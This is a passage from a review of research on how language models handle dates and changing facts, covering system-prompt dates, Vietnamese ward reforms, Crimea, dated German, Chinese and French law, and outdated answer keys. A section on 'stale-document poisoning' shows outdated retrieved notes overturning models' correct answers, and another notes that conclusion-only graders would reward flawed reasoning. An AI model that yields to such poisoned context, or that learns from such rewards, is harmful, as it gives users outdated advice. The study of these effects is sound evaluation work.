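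| Position of the date | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt ("Today is...") | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3; 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| Start of the question ("As of...") | 10–86% for seven of eight models; 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% for seven of eight models; 31% for Muse-Glimmer |
| Earlier turn, or the result of a date tool | 69–99% | 29% for GPT-6-Luna when told to call the tool |

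"Reasoning" here means text a model writes for itself before it answers. With reasoning on and the date in the system prompt, two Claude models did better than in the table. Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 90% of its answers. Opus 5.5 named both provinces but put the old one first 96% of the time, so software that reads only the first province listed would usually record an outdated answer.

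The conditions in the table differ in both wording and position, so Phan and Nguyen also swapped the two phrases. Moving "Today is..." from the system prompt into the question helped six of eight models. Putting "As of..." in the system prompt helped only three and made GPT-5.6-Terra slightly worse. So position matters apart from wording. Phan and Nguyen suggest that models may treat a date in the system prompt as the time of the conversation, and a date in the question as a limit on what the question is about. That fits the results, but they didn't test it directly.

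Offering the models a tool that returns the date had almost no effect. With reasoning off and no instruction to use the tool, five of the six models never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions but still gave the old province every time.

Asking about a date before the reform is a good check, because the old province is then the correct answer. When the question began "As of January 2025", nine of 11 models gave only the old province in at least 88% of answers. GPT-6-Luna and Tencent's HY4 did so in about 45%, so these two did not reliably give the correct province even with the date in the question.

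The exact percentages should be treated with some caution. When Phan and Nguyen repeated runs for four models, overall rates moved by up to ten points, and adding a plain "you are a helpful assistant" moved some rates by as much as 45 points. The 80 wards in each test also come from only 24 provinces that no longer exist, so they are far from 80 independent facts. Despite this uncertainty, most models still show a gap between having the date in the question and having it in the system prompt. For six of them, the gap also held on a larger set of 300 wards. These results all concern one reform in one language.

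### Side effects of a date in the system prompt

A date in the system prompt can also change answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same test questions repeatedly, changing only the date in the system prompt, from 1 January to 31 December 2024. They checked that the multiple-choice questions did not depend on time. A model's accuracy differed between its best and worst dates by up to 6 points on multiple choice and 14 points on grade-school maths problems. Two models swapped first place on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, between one date and the next.

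No date was better than the others, and a date that raised one model's multiple-choice score was about as likely to lower another's as to raise it. Asking one model to reason step by step made its scores vary more, probably because a small difference in the first words can change the rest of the reasoning.

The gap between the best and worst of several hundred runs will be large even if most runs are close together, so these figures overstate the difference in accuracy that two testers would usually see on different days. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reworded the system prompt in six ways for one model, its accuracy varied exactly as much as it did across dates. The date differs from the wording in that software changes it every day without anyone deciding to.

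Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) report a more typical figure in *The Date You Didn't Set*. They compared pairs of dates between 2024 and 2026 for six models on four benchmarks. In the median case, 6.6% of questions switched between right and wrong, but accuracy moved by only 2.3 points because most switches cancelled out. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing the number of questions processed at once. None of the eleven evaluation tools the researchers examined fixes the date by default.

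They recommend using a fixed date and reporting it, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues would rather remove the date where possible. Removing it is reasonable for maths problems, but on time-indexed questions it may be the model's only clue to when "now" is. Muse-Glimmer's score on old addresses fell from 55% to 9% without the date that its software normally inserts. Using a fixed date also causes a problem here, because a tester who picks a date before July 2025 also picks the map from before the merger.

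### Borders that states dispute

Vietnam's provincial borders are an easy case in one respect, because a single government sets them and nobody disputes its authority to do so. Crimea is a harder case because Russia annexed it in March 2014 and has controlled it since, while most states still recognise it as part of Ukraine. For a reference date in 2013, the answer is "Ukraine" whether the label records control or recognition. For 2015, the label also has to specify which of the two it records and, if recognition, whose.

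Models learn from texts that disagree about borders. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million articles from state media, includes both Russian and Ukrainian coverage. Russian state media report 96% to 97% support for "reunification" in Crimea's 2014 referendum. Ukrainian state media describe an illegitimate annexation under military pressure. Dating each article would not reconcile the two accounts, since they cover the same days.

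*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced the BorderLines dataset, which covers 251 disputed territories taken from Wikipedia. Its questions are in the claimants' languages, 49 in all, so a tester can see whether a model gives a territory to one country in one language and to its rival in another. The dataset's table names a known controller for 161 of the territories, so a tester can treat control separately from the claims. But the questions have no date. *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) gives their form as "Is Place P a territory of A) Country X or B) Country Y?" If control of a territory changes, the stored controller becomes an outdated label.

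Newer studies still focus on language and viewpoint. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asks "Who owns Crimea?" as one of 24 political issues, again without a date. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten pairs of opposing statements about the war, two of them on Crimea. One pair sets Russia's historical ties to the peninsula against Ukraine's internationally recognised borders. The labels "pro-Russian" and "pro-Ukrainian" record which side a statement favours, not whether it is true.

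Models sometimes agree. In *Friend or Foe?* (2026), four open-weight models each assigned a 75% probability to the same position on Crimea's annexation when prompted in Russian to answer as an expert. On another question in Russian, two of them were 65 points apart. The paper attributes the agreement to the amount of legal documentation on Crimea in the training text. That is possible, but two of the four also gave identical responses, which makes it doubtful that they reached the figure independently.

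## Laws: finding the version in force on a given day

Courts can go on applying an old law for years after it is amended or repealed, because they usually judge conduct by the law in force when it happened. This principle is known as non-retroactivity. Without it, people would have had to obey rules that did not exist yet. A lawyer in 2026 may therefore need a statute as it stood in 2017.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from German criminal procedure. On 3 March 2017, a police officer stops a motorist who seems drunk and orders a doctor to take a blood sample. The officer deliberately does not ask a judge, although one is on duty at the local court. At the time, Section 81a of the Code of Criminal Procedure left such orders to a judge unless the delay would endanger the investigation, so the order was unlawful. It would have been lawful under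 an amendment that took effect on 24 August 2017, which lets the police order blood tests themselves for certain traffic offences.

"Unlawful" is still the right answer today, and "lawful" is anachronistic. The only cue to apply historical law is the date in the story, and a model has to notice that it matters.

### A test on German statutes

Prior and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, write 697 questions from dated versions of six German statutes, including the civil code and the income tax act. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer accepted 312 of them. They rejected many because the amendment had only changed the wording, or because both versions led to the same result. The accepted questions fall into three categories:

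- **Amended after the cutoff (115 questions).** A tenant objects to an eviction by email on 20 February 2025. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a signed letter on 1 January 2025. A model that knows only the earlier law will give an outdated answer.
- **Older version of one provision (113).** The blood test is one of these.
- **Several provisions, at least one in an older version (84).** In March 2020, an auditor negligently approves false accounts, which costs the company €1.2 million. The company can recover only €1 million, the limit at the time. Today's limit of €1.5 million would cover the whole loss.

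ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered the first category, and ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 answered the other two. All five models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

Each model answered in four settings: from memory, with web search, and with two kinds of retrieval that return only provisions in force on the relevant date. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared each answer with the reference answer and scored several aspects of it from 0 to 1. The table gives the percentages of answers that scored 1 for the conclusion, the reasoning and the version of the law, in that order.

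| Model | Questions | Memory | Web search | Date filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | After cutoff | 40 / 0 / 14 | 47 / 3 / 17 | 83 / 50 / 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | After cutoff | 24 / 0 / 5 | 63 / 17 / 56 | 87 / 51 / 70 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | One provision | 50 / 12 / 35 | 47 / 26 / 45 | 73 / 45 / 56 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Several | 43 / 5 / 18 | 39 / 8 / 31 | 57 / 18 / 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One provision | 35 / 4 / 15 | 64 / 42 / 63 | 79 / 53 / 73 |
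| Claude Opus 4.5 | Several | 26 / 0 / 10 | 64 / 32 / 58 | 74 / 29 / 52 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | One provision | 37 / 4 / 12 | 40 / 5 / 15 | 50 / 34 / 48 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Several | 27 / 0 / 10 | 30 / 1 / 11 | 39 / 7 / 30 |

The last column shows the variant that searches by similarity. The other variant came within seven points of it on conclusions.

Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion in 46 of 115 cases (40%) but never got full marks for its reasoning. Prior and colleagues explain this by the form of the questions. Many have only two possible conclusions, such as lawful or unlawful, so a random guess would be right half the time. A model could also reach the right conclusion from a false belief, for instance that German law had always accepted a tenant's objection by email. ChatGPT-5.1 got full marks for the version of the law in only 16 answers, so at least 30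 of its correct conclusions did not rest on a fully correct version.

The 0% slightly understates the model's reasoning, because it counts only full marks and the average reasoning score was about 0.2. Still, a grader that checked only the conclusion would have accepted all 46 answers. If a developer used that grader's verdicts as rewards, training would also reinforce the reasoning in those answers, whether or not it was correct.

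The prompt probably lowered some of the scores for answering from memory. It instructed the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to give a fixed refusal if they lacked information, but in this setting no texts were provided. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of its 115 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 on a single older provision. Refusing was reasonable given the prompt, but refusals could not earn marks because they contained no conclusion.

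A legal expert also scored 192 of the answers. The expert and the grader model agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest, at 0.70, on questions like the one about the blood test.

### Retrieval with a date filter

For the blood test, retrieval with a date filter works as follows:

1. A search pattern finds the date in the question, 3 March 2017.
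2. The model names the statute concerned, the Code of Criminal Procedure.
3. The software discards every version of its provisions that was not in force on that date, including the version of Section 81a from August 2017.
4. In one variant, the software turns the question and the remaining passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the six passages closest to the question. In the other, the model picks provisions from the statute's table of contents.
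5. The software adds the full text of those provisions to the prompt, and the model answers from it.

The third step matters because similarity is a poor guide to the right version. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) point out in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* that successive versions of an article may differ by a single rate or threshold, so the lists of numbers that represent them are almost the same.

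With the filter, both models that answered the post-cutoff questions reached the right conclusion more than 80% of the time. The gains varied more on the older provisions, and ChatGPT-5.2 got full marks for the version in only about half its answers, even though the software had removed the wrong versions. It may have missed the relevant provision or used the law it learned in training. It also refused 11 of the 113 questions on a single provision.

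Web search was less dependable. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's share of correct conclusions on single older provisions from 35% to 64%, but left ChatGPT-5.2 slightly below its score from memory. The comparison somewhat favours the filter because it had a ready-made collection of dated statute versions to search. The models with built-in web search had to decide whether to search, and then find the right version among pages that mostly describe current law.

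Prior and colleagues also removed the date filter for a subset of the questions. They report "a substantial drop in accuracy" but no figures.

Cymbler and colleagues tested eleven models on 209 questions about French tax law, each asking for a value that applied on a given date. The standard rate of corporate income tax, for example, was 33⅓% in 2018 and has been 25% since 2022. The models scored an average of 3.0% from memory, 2.7% with retrieval from the current tax code, and 98.3% with retrieval that could select among dated versions.

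The two low figures largely result from how they chose the questions. They kept only questions that no model had answered correctly in four attempts from memory, and in 208 of the 209 the right value does not appear in the current text. The gap therefore doesn't show how often models get ordinary tax questions wrong. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that models can find the right value once they have the right version. But looking up a value is easier than arguing a case, and 84% of the questions already named the article.

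Cymbler and colleagues scored the answers with software that looks for the article and the value. They avoided using a model as the grader because it might accept a value from the wrong date if that was the value it had learned. (*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) examines whether model graders check that a document is current.) This risk seems smaller in the German test, where the grader had a reference answer, but the lower agreement on older provisions is some reason for caution.

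A filter must also use the date on which a rule is in force, which *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) distinguishes from the date on which an official system records the rule. The two can be years apart. The French tax code, for example, already contains versions that will take effect as late as 2031. Software that returned the newest text could therefore answer a question about today's law with a version that is not yet in force. A system should also be able to report that no version was in force on a given date, according to the same paper. Developers can also train the search itself with reinforcement learning, as in *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026).

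### Whether models favour newer law

Prior and colleagues looked for a recency bias, a tendency to apply newer law where older law governs. They split the questions on older provisions at 30 October 2014 and compared the two groups. Scores averaged 0.04 to 0.06 higher for the later cases, but the difference was statistically significant only with web search, where it was 0.20 to 0.24. They call their evidence mixed and suggest that search engines favour newer pages.

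This is also an indirect test of the bias. Every question in both halves requires a version of the law that has since changed, so a model that always applied current law should do badly on both. The scores for older cases might be lower only because less text about the older versions is online.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found the opposite tendency in Indian contract law, where chatbots' mistakes about a 2018 amendment and related court decisions tended to follow the law from before the amendment. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI correctly answered 80% to 100% of questions on two long-established topics, but only 70%, 60% and 50%, respectively, on ten cases about the amendment and those decisions. The exact figures for the ten cases mean little, because a single answer changes a score by ten points.

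The averaging that Dhingra and colleagues describe could cause both tendencies. A model would apply the old rule for some time after an amendment, and the new rule once enough text about it had appeared. Neither legal study tested this.

### When new law governs an old contract

The date in a question does not always settle which law applies. China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, marriage, inheritance and other matters. In general, the old statutes still govern earlier events. But the Supreme People's Court issued transitional rules with several exceptions:

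- The Code can apply to earlier events if it better protects people's lawful rights and interests.
- It can fill gaps where the old law had no provision.
- If the parties signed a contract before 2021 and continue to perform it afterwards, the Code governs disputes about the later performance.

Suppose a landlord and a tenant signed a five-year lease in 2019. The old Contract Law applies to a dispute about how the tenant used the flat in 2020, but the Code applies to a dispute about 2022 under the same contract. A date filter set to the day of signing would return the wrong law for the second dispute, and a case that covers both years may need both laws.

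Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested whether models can make this choice. They collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half applying the old statutes and half the Code. A model reads the facts and the plaintiff's claims and names the provisions that apply. The court's own citations serve as the answer key. The score for a case is

score = provisions named in the right version ÷ provisions named by the model, the court or both

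If the court applied the old versions of two provisions, and the model outputs the old version of one and the new version of the other, the score is 1/2. Adding an irrelevant third provision lowers the score to 1/3.

Using court citations in this way keeps the label tied to the facts of the case. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law, explains that if a tester takes questions from old court decisions and scores the answers against current law instead, the result mixes a model's reasoning ability with how much the law has changed since.

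All nine models in the main test scored above 70% on cases under the Code and below 25% on cases under the old statutes. Applying the Code where an old statute governed accounted for between 69% and 94% of each model's errors, weighted by case. This is far stronger evidence of a bias towards newer law than the German test provides, though it concerns one very prominent reform.

The models seemed to have the knowledge they needed. They identified the right statute 88% to 100% of the time when given the text of a provision and two statutes to choose from. They also answered more than 80% of 16 multiple-choice questions about the transitional rules correctly. Some of the Vietnamese results showed the same pattern in reverse, with models that knew the new map answering from the old one.

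Most of the reasoning models did better when reminded to consider the timing of events and retroactivity. With medium reasoning effort, Gemini-3.1-Pro rose from 13% to 50% on old-law cases and GPT-5.4 from 20% to 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest effort rose only from 1% to 11%. The reminder contained no rule for choosing between versions of the law, so Huang and colleagues conclude that the models already had abilities they were not using.

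But they tested the reminder only on old-law cases. The reminder might make models more likely to cite old law in every case, which would lower their scores on cases under the Code. Phan and Nguyen saw this kind of overcorrection with Vietnamese wards.

Results for newer models, without the reminder, give some idea of the trade-off:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Old-law cases | New-law cases |
|---|---|---|---|
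| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 12% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 41% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | None | 3% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Extra high | 36% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 4% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Extra high | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 31% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 32% | 72% |

In the first three models, more reasoning raised the score on old-law cases and lowered it on new-law cases. The gains were larger than the losses, so the models got better at telling the cases apart, but part of the gain may come from citing old law more often in general. At maximum effort, however, GPT-5.6 Sol fell back to 33% on old-law cases.

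### Naming the version and reading amendments

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of nine tasks on time in Chinese law that separates the skills such cases require. Li, Feng and colleagues tested eight models on it. With reasoning on, two of the strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, each ordered the events in a case and counted the days between them with about 98% accuracy.

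The models did much worse at naming the version of a statute in force on a given day. For example, one question was which version of the Arbitration Law was valid on 2 March 1998, and the answer is the original. The best score on this task was 61%. On average, 85% of the errors were answers with the right statute but the wrong version.

In this format, a bare title stands for the original version, so a model that omits "2009 Amendment" has named the wrong one. Without reasoning, 60% of GPT-5.4's version errors were missing labels of this kind, whereas 53% of the version errors from LegalOne-8B, a small model trained on legal text, were labels added to an original version. When Li and colleagues instead supplied a version and asked whether it was in force on a certain date, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash were right more than 90% of the time with reasoning on. Checking a proposed version seems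 much easier for them than recalling one, although a yes-or-no question is also easier to guess.

These questions test memory. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) also tested models that were given the documents. Its benchmark, TIDE, has 3,050 questions on 644 customs documents that Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. Many of the documents amend earlier ones and specify when the change takes effect. In one question, a flight crew member asks how the duty-free baggage allowance has changed over their career. It was $100 in 2012, $300 in 2016, 2023 and 2024, and $150 in 2025.

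The best of nine models, GPT-5.2, averaged 35.4% from memory, 57.1% with ordinary retrieval and 68.5% with the source documents in the prompt. With the documents, it scored 75% on scenarios like the one about the flight crew, and 60% when it had to work out the date from a phrase such as "six years later". Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on the second kind. Ordinary retrieval was especially weak when a question required the whole history of a rule. GPT-5.2 put changes in the right order 66% of the time with the full documents but only 31% with retrieved passages, probably because the search missed some amendments.

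Models scored lowest on questions that begin with a false statement about the rules. With the documents supplied, GPT-5.2 got 26.7% of these right and the best model, Kimi-K2.5, got 27.6%. Sobhani and colleagues conclude that a confident false claim can override the official text. The scoring may exaggerate this effect, because an answer that rejects the claim but omits one of the dates in the reference answer does not get full credit. The claims in their two published examples were also never true (one attributes a tax concession for LED lamps to an order about mobile phones), so the examples show little about how models treat a text that used to be correct.

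### Outdated documents that overturn correct answers

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested models with texts that used to be right. The researchers collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, 87 of them in medicine. For example, doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed such advice. The researchers first asked each question without a document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with a short note containing the old advice and its year. They counted a case as "poisoned" if the second answer was no longer correct.

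In medicine, the note overturned 30% of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% from Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The lower figures are better evidence of a problem, because models that followed the note under the second prompt were doing as instructed. With that same instruction, current documents turned no correct medical answers into wrong ones in any of the six models tested, so adding a document is not harmful in itself.

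Outdated documents can mislead stronger models too. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly, but an outdated document led it to abandon 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The effect was smaller in other fields. When instructed to follow the document, four open-weight models lost 20% to 62% of their correct answers in law and 17% to 35% in software.

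The most effective remedy was to state when the old advice stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 cases with a known end date and showed models the same old document twice, once with the question dated before the advice expired and once with it dated after. A model that uses the dates properly should give the old answer the first time and the new answer the second. The table shows the drop in the share of old answers from the first date to the second, where 1 is a perfect result.

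| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The year of a document and the date of the question were thus almost useless to these models, while the end of the validity interval was enough for the two large ones. This is partly because a model that has the end date only needs to compare two dates, which is much easier than knowing that the advice has changed. Somebody also has to find and record the end date, which is routine for statutes but less so for medical advice.

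Ahmed and colleagues also tried to keep outdated documents out of the prompt. In each search, software ranked one current and two outdated documents by similarity to the question and recency. With correct dates, the ranking reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 points in medicine and law, but more than half of the correct answers were still lost. Without dates, the ranking made little difference, and with wrong dates, the software never selected the current document.

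Ranking by recency makes sense for a patient who needs advice today, but for a question about a blood test in March 2017, it would put the amended Section 81a first and make the model more likely to answer wrongly.

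## Answer keys and verdicts recorded without a date

Unlike statutes, which come with effective dates, answer keys for general-knowledge tests are usually undated, although their writers must have decided on each answer on a particular day.

SelfAware, a test from 2023, asks "What is the most populated country in the world?" and its key has "China". By the United Nations' estimate, India overtook China in April 2023, about a month before SelfAware came out. The answer was therefore outdated from the start, probably because SelfAware took questions from older datasets. A grader that relies on this key in 2026 will make these decisions:

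| Reply | Verdict from the key | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Correct | Outdated |
| India | Wrong | Correct |
| Indonesia | Wrong | Never true |

An outdated answer key marks the current answer wrong, just as it would an answer that was never true. If a developer used these verdicts as rewards, training would favour the outdated answer.

### How common outdated keys are

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for such cases in five widely used tests. They proceeded as follows:

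1. A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a checkable answer that can change.
2. On 18 and 19 July 2025, software searched the web for the current answer to each of them.
3. Eight models, released between July 2023 and September 2024, answered the same questions.
4. A model acting as judge decided whether two answers stated the same fact.

For question i, let yᵢ be the answer in the key, yᵢ* the current answer from the search, and ŷᵢ the model's answer. There are n time-sensitive questions, and 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The two main measures are

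drift score = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ ≠ yᵢ*]

misleading rate = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ* and ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ]

The drift score is the share of keys that differ from the current answer. The misleading rate is the share of questions on which a model gives the current answer and the key marks it wrong. The population question adds to SelfAware's drift score whichever model is tested, but to the misleading rate only for models that answer "India".

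| Test | Questions | Time-sensitive | Drift score | Drifted, as a share of all questions | Misleading rate for GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 11,313 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% | 19.9% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 3,270 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 7,830 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% | 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 817 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% | 23.1% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 2,475 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% | 22.1% |

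Jiang and colleagues emphasise a range of 24% to 64%, which covers only the time-sensitive questions. Multiplying these percentages by the share of questions that are time-sensitive gives the fifth column, where every figure is below 9%. The effect on a model's total score is also limited. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini lost about 4.5 points on TruthfulQA by giving current answers that the key rejected.

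But outdated keys don't lower every model's score by the same amount. Llama-3-8B lost only about 1.6 points on TruthfulQA this way, because it gave the current answer less often. The outdated keys therefore cut GPT-4o-mini's lead over Llama-3-8B by about three points, which could easily change a ranking of models with similar scores.

### Problems with the drift score

Two of the five drift scores, the highest and the lowest, look wrong. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of the time-sensitive questions. If 63.8% of the keys had drifted, the model would have the current answer and the key would be outdated on at least 77.8 + 63.8 − 100 = 41.6% of the questions. The misleading rate should therefore be at least 41.6%, but the published rate is 17.1%.

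Natural Questions has the reverse problem. A misleading rate of 24.1% with a drift score of 24.2% would mean that GPT-4o-mini had the current answer to almost every question whose key had drifted. But it had the current answer to only 37.0% of all the time-sensitive questions, so it would have been right on about 17% of those whose answers had not changed. It's hard to see why a model would do so much better on the changed facts.

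Both drift scores also match, to two decimal places, the share of current answers that another model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave on the same two tests. A copying error would explain this. Without these two tests, the range is 28% to 37%.

Those three figures are approximate. The researchers checked the filter for time-sensitive questions against human judgments on 150 questions. It found all the time-sensitive ones but also flagged 15 stable ones, about a sixth of everything it flagged. The answers to stable questions rarely change, so including them lowers the score. The web search was right in about 90% of the 105 cases that people checked. A wrong search result usually differs from the answer key, which raises the score.

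The search could also miss an outdated key, because its prompt told the model to accept information that was "not the most recent" and to reject outdated information only if it was more than a decade old and nothing mentioned its age. For example, it could find an old article, return "China" and treat the key as current.

The drift score also does not separate corrections from updates, because it counts every key that differs from the current answer, whether or not that key was ever true. Some keys in these tests were never true. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, found factual errors when they reviewed questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Measuring ageing alone would require checking that each old answer was once right.

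A more basic problem is that Jiang and colleagues count the July 2025 answer as correct, although a tester could instead score each model against the answer that was correct at its training cutoff. The July 2025 search results have also been going out of date since they were collected.

Each BoolQ question comes with a passage that contains the answer. Jiang and colleagues subtracted the share of answers that matched the key from the share that matched the current facts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was +2.7 points without the passage and −12.2 points with it. They conclude that outdated passages make models more likely to give obsolete answers. That seems right, but models are also supposed to answer from the passage in this test. If the passage's date were attached, many of these "outdated" answers would be correct for that date.

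### One answer for every date

Even careful annotators can leave out the date. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) studies how to recognise questions whose answers change, but its annotation guidelines lead to answers that expire. For "How old is Yann LeCun?", the guidelines require the exact age and do not accept the date of birth alone. That age will be wrong within a year, but software could calculate the current age from the date of birth on any day.

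Questions about documents with several versions have a similar problem. For *VersionRAG* (2025), annotators audited 120 stored answers about software and British statutes and found one question that named no version, although its stored answer was correct for only one version. That rate is low, but the benchmark is about versions, so its makers had good reason to look for such cases.

Combining several annotators' answers can also hide a change. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), two people used a search engine to judge models' answers and disagreed in 202 of 1,490 cases, some of which involved time-dependent questions. The researchers then added the accepted answers to the key. If the original answer is "China" and an annotator accepts "India", such a key contains both. The current answer then counts as correct, but so do "China" in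 2026 and "India" for 1990.

### Leaving changeable questions out

Some researchers avoid the problem by removing questions whose answers change. Wang and colleagues tested how well software and language models grade answers by comparing their verdicts with human ones. To keep the human verdicts reliable, they removed questions such as "Who is the current US president?" and pairs whose stored answer was plainly wrong. This reduced their Natural Questions sample from 3,610 to 3,020 and their TriviaQA sample from 2,000 to 1,938. They don't report how many questions they removed for each reason.

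Wang and colleagues kept some answer keys that contained factual errors and judged the models against them. Their data include some keys that were never true but very few that are outdated, so a grader could do well on this test without being able to handle facts that have changed.

*KNVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same rule for questions about pictures. Annotators first decide whether the answer changes over time, and skip the question if it does. The guidelines class "the player with the most goals in the World Cup so far" as changeable, because the answer changes over decades, and the tallest mountain in the world as stable.

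Cheng and colleagues' rule asks annotators to predict which facts will last. In 2020, China had long been the most populous country, so an annotator following the rule could reasonably have kept the question from SelfAware. The rule removes facts that change often but keeps those that change rarely, which nobody may think to check again.

Newer guidelines can remove questions whose answers change, even if the guidelines never mention time. Annotators for *UrduMMLU* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions in Urdu, skip a question if about a minute of searching does not settle it, or if two options still seem equally plausible after checking. *UrduMMLU* drops a question if either of its two annotators is unsure or if they choose different answers. This is sensible quality control, but if the annotators disagree because one used an older source and the other a newer one, the rule discards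 the evidence that the answer depends on the date along with the question.

Excluding questions whose answers can change keeps an answer key accurate for longer, but the test then cannot measure how a model handles questions about office-holders, borders or laws. Some test sets keep such questions and state the date in each one.

### One verdict for several periods

Fact-checkers can't leave out everything that changes, because many of the claims they check are about current events. For *AVERITEC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) collected 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Annotators gave each claim one of four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking.

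Their guidelines include a rule about time. If a claim covers a period and the evidence refutes it at some points but not at others, the whole claim is refuted. In symbols, if P(t) means that the claim holds at time t, the rule is

supported only if P(t) is true for every t in the period; refuted if P(t) is false for any t in the period

By definition, a claim with "always" or "never" is false if it fails at any time it covers. The guidelines' example is "Alice has always been a strong supporter of industrial subsidies". This claim is false if Alice opposed them for even one year, regardless of her support in other years.

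The real example in the guidelines is the claim that "Poland has had no terror attacks". The evidence showed none before 2015 but some afterwards, so the claim is labelled "refuted". This label is also sound, because the claim covers everything up to the day someone makes it. On that evidence, though, the same sentence would have been true in 2014, and a reader can't tell that from "refuted" without a date.

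The rule loses more information when a claim covers a period and is true for part of it. The claim "Donald Trump was president from 2017 to 2025" is false as a whole because of Biden's term, but the evidence also confirms that Trump was president for the first four years. A fact-checker would normally explain this in the article, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues also store a written justification with each verdict. Training a classifier on only the claim and the label discards that explanation.

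Present-tense claims are harder still. Suppose Alice used to oppose industrial subsidies and now supports them. Under the guidelines, "Alice is a strong supporter of industrial subsidies" may count as conflicting evidence because it doesn't mention the recent change. Readers can tell from the label that the claim could mislead them, but not that it is true now and was false before, which is all a later reader would need.

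The dataset contains much of the information missing from the labels. Annotators record the date of the claim, who made it and who published it, and the researchers save copies of the web pages used as evidence. The annotators' search tool shows only documents from before the claim, to keep later events from affecting the verdict, but this is imperfect because search engines sometimes get publication dates wrong. Still, these fields tie a verdict to a known date, so a reader can work out whether it needs rechecking.

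### Verdicts that expire

A verdict copied from a fact-checker into a dataset stays the same even if the facts later change. In *DEFAME*, Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2025) examined their fact-checking system's apparent mistakes on MOCHEG, a set of claims up to May 2022, and found that some of the stored verdicts or explanations had gone out of date.

One claim is "A company is developing a lab-grown chicken nugget made from feathers." Snopes judged that there was too little information for a verdict because nobody knew when the nuggets would reach the shops. Braun and colleagues point out that lab-grown meat has since gone on sale in parts of the world. The example is weaker than it looks, because the claim is about one company developing a product, and the sale of other lab-grown meat doesn't settle that. The article they cite is from December 2020, so Snopes's explanation was probably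 out of date before anyone put the dataset together.

Their other examples are clearer. Whether Oreos have a new Lady Gaga-themed cookie depends on when someone asks, as does whether Al Gore's home uses far more energy than the average American one. They did not count how many of MOCHEG's verdicts had expired, so these cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Braun and colleagues propose four remedies, which would have quite different effects:

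- **Add timestamps to claims and verdicts.** This keeps the old verdict and lets a tester judge it as of its own date.
- **Remove time-sensitive claims.** This prevents expired verdicts but also prevents any test of changing facts.
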